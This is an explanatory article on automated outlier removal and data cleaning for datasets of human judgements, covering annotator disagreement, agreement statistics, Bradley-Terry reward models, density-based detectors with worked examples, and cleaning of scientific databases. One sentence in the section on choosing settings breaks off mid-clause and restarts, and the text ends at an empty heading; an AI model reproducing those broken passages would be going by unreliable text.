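# Automated outlier removal and data cleaning for datasets of human judgements

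## What cleaning means for data made of human judgements

Data cleaning means finding bad records in a dataset and correcting or removing them. Sun and Zhang (2020) give roughly that definition in *Distance-based Data Cleaning* and add that most methods compare a record with its neighbours and treat it as probably wrong if it differs from records it should resemble. Automated outlier removal is one form of data cleaning. An outlier is an entry far from the others by some stated measure, and it may be wrong or merely rare. Density-based methods, for instance, flag entries that have few close neighbours.

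Removing outliers from thermometer readings is mostly harmless, because there was one true temperature and a reading of 400 degrees in a bedroom is an error. Many of the datasets behind current AI systems record human judgements instead. An annotator (a person who labels, rates or compares things for a dataset) looks at an item, such as a comment, a photograph or a pair of chatbot answers, and records a label. When one annotator's label differs from the rest, she may have made a mistake, but she may also have read the item differently or cared about something the others did not. Software that removes outliers treats these cases alike, which causes most of the difficulty in cleaning such data.

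### Three kinds of dataset

In the simplest kind of dataset, annotators put each item into a category, for example by labelling a comment as hate speech or not, or an image as a cat or a dog. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, is an example. These class labels are used to train classifiers, models that assign the same categories to new items.

Other datasets hold ratings on a scale. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States to score answers to prompts. Language models wrote nearly all the answers. At least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The published dataset has 21,362 rated answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. It is used to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. Training reduces the squared difference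 between the model's five scores for each answer and the human ratings. Developers can then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The third kind is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 comparisons, each rated by three to five annotators on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Preference pairs can train reward models too, or they can train the language model itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) lists HelpSteer3 among the four public sources of its training data for reward models.

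Subtracting one rating from another gives a preference, and more detailed records yield more pairs to compare. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two datasets that differ in this way. In PRISM, people scored every candidate answer from 1 to 100, so any two answers make a pair, and the gap between their scores gives a rough strength of preference. In the Community dataset, people only marked their favourite of four answers, so we can't recover how they would have ordered the other three.

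Whether the dataset still holds each annotator's own label matters even more for cleaning. Most projects aggregate, merging several annotators' labels for an item into one by majority vote or averaging. A unanimous item can then look the same as a split one. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep their separate labels. MultiPref is one of the few, with 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. HelpSteer2 was first released with only aggregated scores, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later released the individual labels in *Diverging Preferences*.

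### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues print an item from MultiPref that can illustrate all the main causes of disagreement between annotators. The prompt is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, while the other lists some ways. Suppose (the details from here on are invented) that three annotators prefer the refusal and a fourth, Dana, prefers the list. Why might Dana prefer it?

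She may have meant to choose the refusal and clicked on the wrong side. That is a slip.

The item may also be ambiguous. "Physically discipline" could mean hitting a dog or holding it back by the collar, and it is unclear from the prompt which is meant. Dana took it to mean holding the dog back and found the refusal irrelevant.

Or Dana understood the question as the others did but has different tastes in answers. She likes a reply that engages with what the user asked, and the refusal struck her as a lecture.

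Or she thinks a light smack is a proper part of raising a dog, and the other three think hitting animals is wrong. This is a difference of values, and rewording the prompt will not remove it.

All four stories look the same in the dataset, with one label for the list and three for the refusal. Only the slip is strictly an annotation error, meaning a label that its own annotator would reject on careful review. The other three are human label variation, meaning disagreement between annotators who each have a valid reason for their label.

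Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues with four categories: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity there includes both taste and values. These seem worth separating, because a developer can satisfy two tastes by letting users pick a style, but that would not resolve a dispute about hitting animals. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) instead splits ambiguity by whether the instructions or the item gives too little information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) has an example of each. In "Berlin decided ...", annotators cannot know whether to mark Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the instructions explain how to treat cities that stand for governments. With a reclaimed slur, the instructions may be clear,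 but the annotator still needs to know who wrote the text.

Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause, allowing several causes per item. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and the team concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. But the researchers inferred the causes from the items and did not ask the annotators. Their scheme also has no category for misclicks (its "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers), so it cannot be used to count them.

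In *ToxiREX*, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators disagreed with a colleague's reading but accepted it as valid.

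There is a circle to watch for here, which Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, and then use the supposed subjectivity of the task to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Breaking out of it takes outside evidence, such as putting the same item to the same annotator again. (In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.)

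### What a cleaner can do with a flagged label

After flagging an entry, the program or person cleaning the data can remove it, correct it, give it less weight, or keep it.

Cleaning can remove a single label, every label on an item, or every label from an annotator, and it can discard more than half of the data. For the test set in *MER 2026* (2026), three annotators each chose the better of two descriptions of the emotion in a video. The organisers collected 1,000 comparisons and kept the 380 that reached consensus. A model's score on that set does not measure its performance on the other 620.

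Correction replaces the label with a new one, which may come from the annotator on a second look, an expert or a model's guess. For a preference pair, this usually means flipping the label, so that the chosen and rejected items swap places. Flipping Dana's label restores what she meant if she misclicked, but if she disagreed about pets, it records an opinion she does not hold.

A label given less weight stays in the training data but has less effect on the model. Gruber and colleagues cite early work of this type, which built agreement between annotators into the training loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce).

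Keeping a label can mean leaving it unchanged or recording the annotators' split as a soft label. If three of four annotators choose the refusal and Dana does not, the soft label is 0.75, while a majority vote would make the training target 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels this way from four public preference datasets. Majority voting discards Dana's label without anyone having flagged it, so a project that aggregates this way has already done a lot of cleaning, even if it doesn't call it that.

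Harvey and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the source of disagreement. Retraining or dropping annotators makes sense for errors, ambiguity calls for better instructions, and items that lack necessary information need to be reprocessed or removed. Mistaking one source for another can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who took low agreement as a sign of error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when agreement that low across a whole task was more likely due to a fault in the task.

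### Agreement corrected for chance

To decide what to flag, or whether a dataset needs cleaning at all, most teams start with inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often different annotators give an item the same label. The raw percentage misleads because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each category. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and below 0 for agreement worse than chance.

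*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) works through an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 items, so $P_o$ = 0.7. Annotator A uses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items, and both would say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That makes $P_e$ = 0.54, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35.

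The correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one category dominates. If both annotators call 95% of utterances statements, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls this the kappa paradox and lists alternatives that work better on lopsided data. For ratings, the usual choice is weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. James also notes that the usual labels for kappa values, such as "moderate" or "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds.

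High agreement does not show that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Cleaning adds another problem, because removing disagreement automatically raises kappa. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which its creators credit partly to filtering out outlying labels and comparisons with high disagreement, so the figure depends on the filter as well as the annotators.

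### From preferences to scores

A preference pair records which answer won. To get from there to a score for each answer, reward models mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has some reward $r$ and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

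If a reward model gives two answers equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices probable, by reducing the loss $-\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected})$ over all pairs. If the model already gives the better answer a lead of 2, a correctly labelled pair adds a loss of about 0.13. If the label is wrong, the pair adds about 2.13, and the training step shifts the rewards strongly in the wrong direction. This is why developers worry about even a modest share of wrong pairs.

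Dana's item received three votes for the refusal and one for the list. If all four labels go into training, the lead that fits them best is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. If a majority vote comes first, the one remaining label favours the refusal, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the lead grows past 1.1. Bradley-Terry represents a split only as a smaller lead, whatever its cause. A population in which everyone prefers the refusal and a quarter of the labels are misclicks produces the same 0.75 as one in which a quarter of the people really want the list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

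### Precision and recall of a cleaner

Recall and precision measure how well a cleaner works. Recall is the share of wrong labels it catches, and precision is the share of the labels it flags that are wrong. A cleaner can do well on one and badly on the other, and often does when wrong labels are rare.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 labels, 5% are wrong. A cleaner that catches 80% of the wrong labels and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones would flag 400 wrong labels and 950 right ones.

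| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Left | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

The cleaner's recall is 80%. Its precision is 400/1,350, or about 30%, so roughly 70% of the labels it removed were correct. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so even a small error rate on the correct labels removes more of them than a high success rate removes wrong ones. With the same cleaner and 20% of the labels wrong, precision would be about 67%. An error rate measured on a very noisy dataset is therefore a poor guide to what the same software will do to a fairly clean one.

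Whether the cleaning was worthwhile depends on which 950 correct labels it removed. It cut the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 1.2%, and a large dataset can spare a random tenth of its correct labels. But a cleaner that looks for labels out of line with the rest does not remove them at random. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 correct labels came from annotators with an unusual but valid view. In the worst case, all 950 come from that group, leaving only 50 labels that reflect the view in a dataset that now looks cleaner by every measure of agreement.

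Both figures also depend on someone having decided which labels are wrong. The annotator can tell whether a label was a slip by looking at the item again. If Dana does so and stands by her choice, her label belongs with the 9,500, however far it is from the other three.

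## Finding outliers by distance and density

Before a program can remove outlying labels, it has to measure how far each label is from the rest. The methods in this section are unsupervised, so they need no examples of entries known to be wrong. Most of them give every entry an outlier score, and someone then picks a threshold above which entries count as outliers. Sikder and Batarseh (2021), in *Outlier Detection using AI*, start from the statistician Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different process produced it. They add that how far is far enough is a subjective judgement. With human judgements, the different process could be a misclick or an opinion that few of the annotators share.

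To illustrate the methods, suppose six annotators rate how offensive a joke is on a sliding scale from 0 to 10, and give it 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 6.0 and 6.1. The last two annotators may have misread the scale, or the joke may be about people like them.

### Distance from the middle

A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is 3.63 and the standard deviation is 1.90, so even 6.1 is only 1.3 standard deviations away, because the two high ratings raise both the mean and the standard deviation. No value in a set of $n$ can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.04 for six values and first exceeds 3 at eleven. Most preference datasets have far fewer ratings per item than that, so the rule would never flag anything within a single item.

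The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids the problem by using medians throughout:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\,|x_i - m|, \qquad \text{score}(x_i) = \frac{|x_i - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $m$ is the median of all the values. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and common thresholds are 3 and 3.5. The median of the six ratings is 2.7, and their distances from it are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 3.3 and 3.4. The median of those distances is 0.55, so the high ratings score 4.0 and 4.2 and the other four score below 1.

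The MAD remains reliable as long as fewer than half the values are bad, but it works poorly on coarse scales. If two annotators rate an answer 3 out of 4 and a third rates it 4, the MAD is zero, so the third rating gets an infinite outlier score for differing by one point. The MAD also assumes that valid values cluster around a single center. If annotators split into two groups, the median may not represent either one.

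### Distance from neighbours

Neighbour methods measure how close each entry is to similar entries, rather than to a single centre. The simplest, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), scores each entry by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 1, the ratings 6.0 and 6.1 each score 0.1, because they are each other's nearest neighbour. Those are the lowest scores in the set, and the most suspicious rating is 2.9, at 0.4. With k = 2, 6.0 and 6.1 score 3.1 and 3.2, and no other rating scores above 0.6. In general, a tight group of $m$ entries gets high scores only once k is at least $m$, because for any smaller k the k-th nearest neighbour is inside the group.

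kNN also applies one threshold everywhere, although a gap that is remarkable in a crowded part of the data may be ordinary in a sparse part. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing each entry's surroundings with those of its neighbours. It takes three steps.

First comes the reachability distance from a point A to a neighbour B:

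$$\text{reach}_k(A,B) = \max\{\,d_k(B),\ d(A,B)\,\}$$

Here $d(A,B)$ is the ordinary distance and $d_k(B)$ is the distance from B to its k-th nearest neighbour. Taking the larger of the two makes all points very close to B count as equally close, which keeps tiny random gaps from dominating the result.

Then the local density of A is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours, $N_k(A)$:

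$$\text{lrd}_k(A) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \text{reach}_k(A,B)\right)^{-1}$$

The score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of A itself:

$$\text{LOF}_k(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N_k(A)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(B)}{\text{lrd}_k(A)}$$

A score near 1 means that the area around A is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours. A score of 3 means that the area around A is about a third as crowded.

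For the rating 6.0 with k = 2, the neighbours are 6.1 and 2.9. The reachability distance is 3.2 to 6.1 (6.1's distance to its own second neighbour) and 3.1 to 2.9. The average is 3.15, and its reciprocal is the density, 0.317. The neighbours have densities of 0.317 and 2.0, and dividing their average by 0.317 gives an LOF of 3.65. The rating 6.1 gets the same score, and the other four fall between 0.89 and 1.11. With k = 1, 6.0 and 6.1 are each other's only neighbour, so both score exactly 1.

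### Isolation by random cuts

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008, cuts the data at random instead of measuring distances. It picks a random feature, cuts the data at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, and keeps cutting each piece the same way until every entry is alone or a depth limit is reached. Each full set of cuts forms a tree, and the method builds many trees. Entries far from the rest tend to end up alone after few cuts.

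With the six ratings, the first cut lands somewhere between 2.0 and 6.1, and about 76% of the time it lands in the wide gap between 2.9 and 6.0. One more cut then separates 6.0 from 6.1, so each has taken two. In those trees, 2.3 and 2.5 need between 3.6 and 3.7 cuts on average. The score rescales the average number of cuts $h(x)$:

$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

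$H_{n-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)$, and $c(n)$ is roughly the expected number of cuts for an ordinary entry among $n$. The usual settings are 100 trees, each built from a random sample of 256 entries, and $c(256)$ is about 10.2. An entry that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

### DBSCAN and the smallest group that counts

Ester and colleagues published DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) in 1996. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points, and the algorithm sorts entries into clusters and treats the rest as noise.

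1. Count the points within the radius of each point, including the point itself. If the count reaches the minimum, the point is a core point.
2. Put core points that lie within the radius of one another in the same cluster, and keep following the chain.
3. A point that isn't core but lies within the radius of a core point is a border point, and joins that point's cluster.
4. All remaining points are noise.

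Take a radius of 1 and a minimum of 3. Each of the four low ratings has all four within reach, so all are core points and form one cluster. The rating 6.0 has only itself and 6.1 within reach, which makes two, and no core point is nearby. Both high ratings are noise. (A seventh rating of 3.8 would be a border point, with only itself and 2.9 within reach.) If the minimum is 2, however, 6.0 and 6.1 become core points and form a cluster of their own. Changing the radius can even reverse the result:

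| Radius | Minimum points | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | the four low ratings | 6.0, 6.1 |
| 1 | 2 | the four low ratings; 6.0 and 6.1 | none |
| 0.15 | 2 | 6.0 and 6.1 | the four low ratings |
| 3.2 | 3 | all six together | none |

The ratings are the same in every row. Choosing a minimum of 3 instead of 2 means deciding that two annotators who agree with each other are too few to be a group, and that their ratings will count as errors. The effect of that choice depends on how many people the project hired. If a tenth of the population finds the joke offensive, a random panel of six has a 47% chance of including at least one such person, but less than a 2% chance of including three or more. A minimum of 3 would therefore almost always discard their ratings, even when they are sincere.

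HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN that Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced in 2013, does not need a radius. A point's core distance is its distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them, which moves isolated points further from the others. It then links all the points with the shortest possible set of connections and cuts these from longest to shortest, splitting the data into smaller and denser pieces, as if one had run DBSCAN at every radius. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities.

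This helps when some clusters are dense and others loose, because no single radius suits both. But HDBSCAN has a minimum cluster size, and when a smaller group splits off from a larger cluster, its points count as strays. For the six ratings, HDBSCAN first removes the connection between 2.9 and 6.0, which has a length of 3.1. The pair on the far side is again a cluster if the minimum is 2, or two stray points if it is 3.

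### Wrong records and rare ones in species databases

Biologists have tried DBSCAN on databases where experts can check many of the outliers. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) combines records of where people have found plants, animals and fungi. GBIF's *Outlier Detection Using DBSCAN* describes a trial that ran the algorithm on each species with between 30 and 30,000 distinct locations, using a radius of 1,500 km and a minimum of 3 points.

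Two of the flagged points were a botanical garden in Denver and a herbarium (a collection of dried plants) in Norway. Most users studying where a species grows wild would want to drop these, although someone cataloguing garden plants might not. The trial also flagged animal records from islands, other remote places and seas where few people have looked, and their locations may well be correct. Groups that biologists have sampled well, such as birds and mammals, had few outliers, and GBIF warns that a high share of outliers in a dataset could mean many errors or just a poorly sampled region.

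Zhuang, Zhang and Grassle, in *Identifying erroneous data using outlier detection techniques*, ran the same algorithm on three marine species in the Ocean Biogeographic Information System (OBIS), with 338, 840 and 7,125 records. They report that it found all the single records far from any cluster. They note that some outliers in OBIS are rare sightings or lone museum specimens, so they want an expert to pick out the real errors among the flagged records. They also suggest checking other measurements, such as water temperature, which may be better sampled than location and so give better evidence of a mistake. For example, a record of a tropical fish in near-freezing water is suspicious even in a part of the sea that ships seldom visit.

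Datasets of human judgements are thinly sampled where a project hired only one or two annotators from a group. If a detector flags those annotators as outliers, running it again on the same data won't show whether their judgements are errors or typical of their group. The dataset builder can investigate by recruiting more annotators from that group.

### Masking and swamping

One of the OBIS results shows the opposite failure. Among the records of *Albula vulpes*, a marine bonefish, a point at 44.15°N, 6.03°E lies far from all the others, but DBSCAN kept it because 12 separate records have those coordinates. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the point is not an outlier in the usual sense, but the coordinates are on land in south-eastern France. Unless they are a misprint, the 12 records probably share one mistake.

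When outliers hide one another like this, statisticians call it masking. The two high ratings masked each other twice above, by inflating the standard deviation and by being each other's nearest neighbour. The reverse, swamping, happens when outliers make good entries look bad. The four low ratings have a mean of 2.43, which is close to 2.0. Including the two high ratings raises the mean to 3.63, so a rule that drops everything more than 1.5 from the mean would now drop 2.0 as well.

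In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured masking by copying the anomalies in their test datasets up to six times. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal entry (0.5 is chance). At six copies, the median change in AUROC was −16.43% for unsupervised detectors and 0.13% for supervised ones, which learn from labelled anomalies. They attribute the difference to unsupervised methods relying on anomalies being few.

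Isolation forest is partly protected against repeated errors because each tree uses a small sample. If a dataset of 10,000 entries contains 20 copies of an error, a sample of 256 has about a 40% chance of including at least one copy and about a 9% chance of including two or more. Other detectors need a larger k or minimum group size, but a setting high enough to catch 12 copies of one mistake will also flag 12 people who share an unusual view.

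### Choosing settings without labels

When the true errors are already labelled, one can try many settings and keep the best. Without labels, people use rules of thumb. For DBSCAN, Ester and colleagues suggested sorting the points by distance to their k-th neighbour, plotting the distances and setting the radius where the curve bends sharply upwards. For the six ratings with k = 2, the sorted distances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 3.1 and 3.2, so the bend is clear and any radius between 0.6 and 3.1 would work. With k = 1, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and there is no bend. The plot therefore helps in choosing a radius only after someone has decided how large a group has to be.

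For LOF, Breunig and colleagues proposed computing each entry's score over a range of k and keeping the highest. This guards against masking, but it also flags any small group that looks odd at even one value of k. Many programs instead have the user enter the expected share of outliers, then flag that share of entries. If the user enters 5%, the program flags 5% of the entries even when the dataset has no errors.

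Checking a few entries by hand seems better than any of these. In the *ADBench* experiments, most semi-supervised methods, which combine a few labelled anomalies with many unlabelled entries, beat the best unsupervised detector once 1% of the anomalies had labels. There was an exception that I would not have guessed, to judge by how the field talks about labels: when

When Han and colleagues planted anomalies of a single known type, the unsupervised detector best suited to that type usually beat the methods that used labels. For a dataset of judgements, labels could come from asking a sample of annotators to recheck their flagged entries.

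### How the detectors compare

*ADBench* tested 30 algorithms, 14 of them unsupervised, on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. It trained each algorithm with default settings on 70% of a dataset, anomalies included, and scored it on the other 30%. No unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest.

The tests with planted anomalies partly explain this. LOF did best on local anomalies, which are odd only relative to their immediate surroundings, while kNN did best on global anomalies, which are scattered across the whole range of the data. LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, which sit together away from everything else. In data on human judgements, such a cluster may be a minority with a shared view, so a detector that misses it could be the safer choice.

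Later comparisons disagree about how the detectors rank. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports mean AUROC on 47 of the *ADBench* datasets. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets. Of these, 790 contain real anomalies such as faults and frauds, 856 treat the largest category of a classification dataset as normal and the others as outliers, and 800 are synthetic. The table gives average ranks from *MacrOData*, where lower is better.

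| Detector | Mean AUROC, 47 datasets | Rank, all 2,446 | Rank, real faults | Rank, classification | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 9.56 | 8.43 | 7.99 | 12.02 |
| kNN | 0.729 | 6.68 | 6.76 | 6.51 | 6.77 |
| LOF | 0.658 | 6.20 | 6.86 | 6.97 | 4.92 |

Isolation forest ranks first of the three on the older datasets and last on the newer ones. Ding and colleagues argue that *ADBench* mostly contains global outliers that resemble random noise, and that it is too small and includes near-duplicate datasets. In their own overall ranking, LOF beats kNN only because of the synthetic data; kNN is slightly ahead on both real collections. OutFormer, a pretrained model from members of the same team, had the best average rank, 4.84.

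More important for cleaning, *MacrOData* trained its detectors only on normal entries. With no outliers in the training data, outliers cannot be one another's neighbours, so masking hardly arises. Someone cleaning a dataset has no known-clean portion to train on, and the *ADBench* design is closer to that situation.

These AUROC figures are also unimpressive for data cleaning. The hypothetical cleaner described earlier would have an AUROC of about 0.85, well above any average in the table, yet most of the labels it removed were correct.

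### Distances between texts

Before these detectors run on comments or chatbot answers, a language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. The embeddings in *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) have between 300 and 4,096 numbers, or dimensions, and distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

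The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension. If the $d$ dimensions are independent, the average of this sum grows in proportion to $d$ and its standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the spread relative to the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. For points spread evenly over a cube, distances vary by about 6% around their average in 100 dimensions and by about 1% in 4,096. The nearest neighbour is then barely nearer than the farthest point, and both kNN and LOF depend on that difference. The effect is weaker in real embeddings, because their dimensions are correlated and the texts occupy a small part of the space.

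Results depend at least as much on what the distances measure. Xiao and Fan combined ten detectors with 33 kinds of embedding and trained each combination on normal texts only. When the normal texts were Wikipedia entries from one category and the anomalies came from others, the average AUROC across detectors reached 98% with the best embedding. When the normal texts were positive IMDB film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones, the average ranged from 44% to 56% across embeddings, which is about chance. On a second set of film reviews, the best average was 72%. Negative film reviews have the same subject matter as positive ones, and their embeddings lie among them.

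An annotator's label may depend on such a difference in tone. And if a detector runs on the texts alone, a misclick on an ordinary comment doesn't affect its scores. To find the misclick, a program has to compare the label with those of similar items, as nearest-neighbour label checks do, or with the other labels on the same item.

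## Removing conflicting and out-of-date records from compiled databases

People who maintain scientific databases have long had to compare several entries for the same thing. A compiled database gathers results that many people published separately, so it often contains conflicting records, which cannot all be true. It may also contain stale records, which were acceptable when made but which later work has superseded.

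The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains a database of this kind for stopping powers. A material's stopping power is the energy that a fast ion loses per unit of distance it travels through the material. For targets made of a single element, the database has 36,544 measurements of 706 combinations of ion and target, and the oldest date from 1928. Measurements of the same combination sometimes differ by far more than the experimenters' own error margins. Bivort Haiek, Mendez and colleagues (2022), in *ESPNN*, wanted to train a neural network on these data but judged that cleaning them by hand would take too much work, so they automated the cleaning.

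### Three filters for stopping powers

The team first ran DBSCAN on the measurements for each combination. DBSCAN groups points that have enough close neighbours and treats the rest as noise. They plotted stopping power against energy, rescaled the axes to similar sizes, and used a radius of 0.025 and a minimum of 3 points. For oxygen ions in gold, this gave 26 clusters and 181 noise points. Deleting all the noise points would have removed too much data, so they added three filters that accept or reject a whole publication at a time.

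1. **Year of publication.** Work out what share of the publication's energy range newer publications on the same combination also cover. If the share is 60% or less, keep the publication and skip the other filters.
2. **Isolated results.** Drop the publication if DBSCAN marked more than 45% of its points as noise.
3. **Support from other sources.** Find the publication's largest cluster. If more than 45% of the points in that cluster come from this publication alone, drop it.

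For combinations with very few publications, the team raised the thresholds to about 1, which keeps nearly everything.

The first filter keeps measurements that nobody has repeated. DBSCAN marked the low-energy results for oxygen in gold as noise, but the filter kept them because no newer work covered those energies. However, the same rule always passes the newest publication on a combination, and the other two filters never check it, so a faulty new experiment would enter the training data.

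The third filter can also remove results that another laboratory has confirmed. Suppose a cluster has 20 points from a 1985 paper and 20 from a 2005 paper that agrees with it and covers the same energies. The 1985 paper supplies 50% of the cluster, so the filter drops the 1985 points. This does little harm to the curve, since the 2005 points remain, but the dataset then contains less evidence for the curve than the laboratories collected.

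For hydrogen in gold, the filters removed only pre-1980 data. For oxygen in gold, they removed the older of several overlapping sets of results and left a smooth curve. For hydrogen in nickel, copper and zinc, most of the disagreement near the peak of the curve remained. The cleaning removed more than a fifth of the data, leaving about 28,000 measurements. The team did not try to remove all the scatter, because strict filtering seemed to make the network overfit, or follow its training points too closely.

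### What the cleaning did to prediction error

The trained network had a mean error of 5.7% on 1,400 held-out measurements. However, the team set these aside after cleaning, so the filters had already removed many of the measurements that are hardest to predict, the ones that disagreed with the rest.

A second test avoided this problem. The team cleaned only the data published up to 2013, trained a network on them, and tested it on uncleaned measurements from later years. The network's mean error was 7.0%, against 11.4% for SRIM, the most widely used program for calculating stopping powers, which also draws on data up to 2013. Most of the advantage came from hydrogen, where the network's error was 7.0% and SRIM's was 19.2%. For beryllium and heavier ions, the errors were 6.2% and 6.6%.

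Neither test isolates the effect of cleaning. SRIM is a different kind of model, built on a formula that physicists fitted to data, so it would probably give different predictions even from the same measurements. Isolating the filters' effect would require training the same network on the uncleaned data and testing it on the same later measurements. Bivort Haiek and colleagues report no such run, so although their network predicts well after training on cleaned data, it might have predicted just as well without the cleaning.

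How to filter records by year also depends on why they go out of date. The stopping power of gold has not changed since 1928, so an old measurement of it is out of date only if researchers have since corrected it using better instruments. But even an accurate street address goes out of date when the person moves.

### Rules that records can break

Database research usually starts from rules instead of distances, and its standard example is addresses. *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions*, by Chomicki and Marcinkowski, describes a table that lists a person named Brown at both 115 Klein and 120 Maple in Amherst. The table is supposed to have only one city and one street for each name. Such a rule is called an integrity constraint, and rows that jointly break it are called conflicting tuples.

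Subset repair deletes records until no constraint is broken, without deleting any it could have kept. The Brown table has two possible repairs, one for each address. The number of possible repairs doubles with each person who has two addresses, so 20 such people give 2²⁰ repairs, or over a million.

One option is to choose the repair that deletes the fewest records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair*, distinguish this from a minimal deletion, where putting back any deleted record would bring back a conflict. Suppose three electricity bills give the average temperature for the same November as 12, 12 and 15 degrees. Deleting the 15 and deleting both 12s are both minimal, but deleting the 15 removes fewer records. Finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Repairs can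 also tie for the fewest deletions, as with Brown.

A more cautious option is to delete nothing and give only answers that are true in every repair. Chomicki and Marcinkowski call these consistent answers. Brown lives in Amherst in both repairs, so the database can still answer a question about his city. Deleting both of his records would lose that information, and keeping only one might give the wrong street.

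### How density chooses, and how it fails

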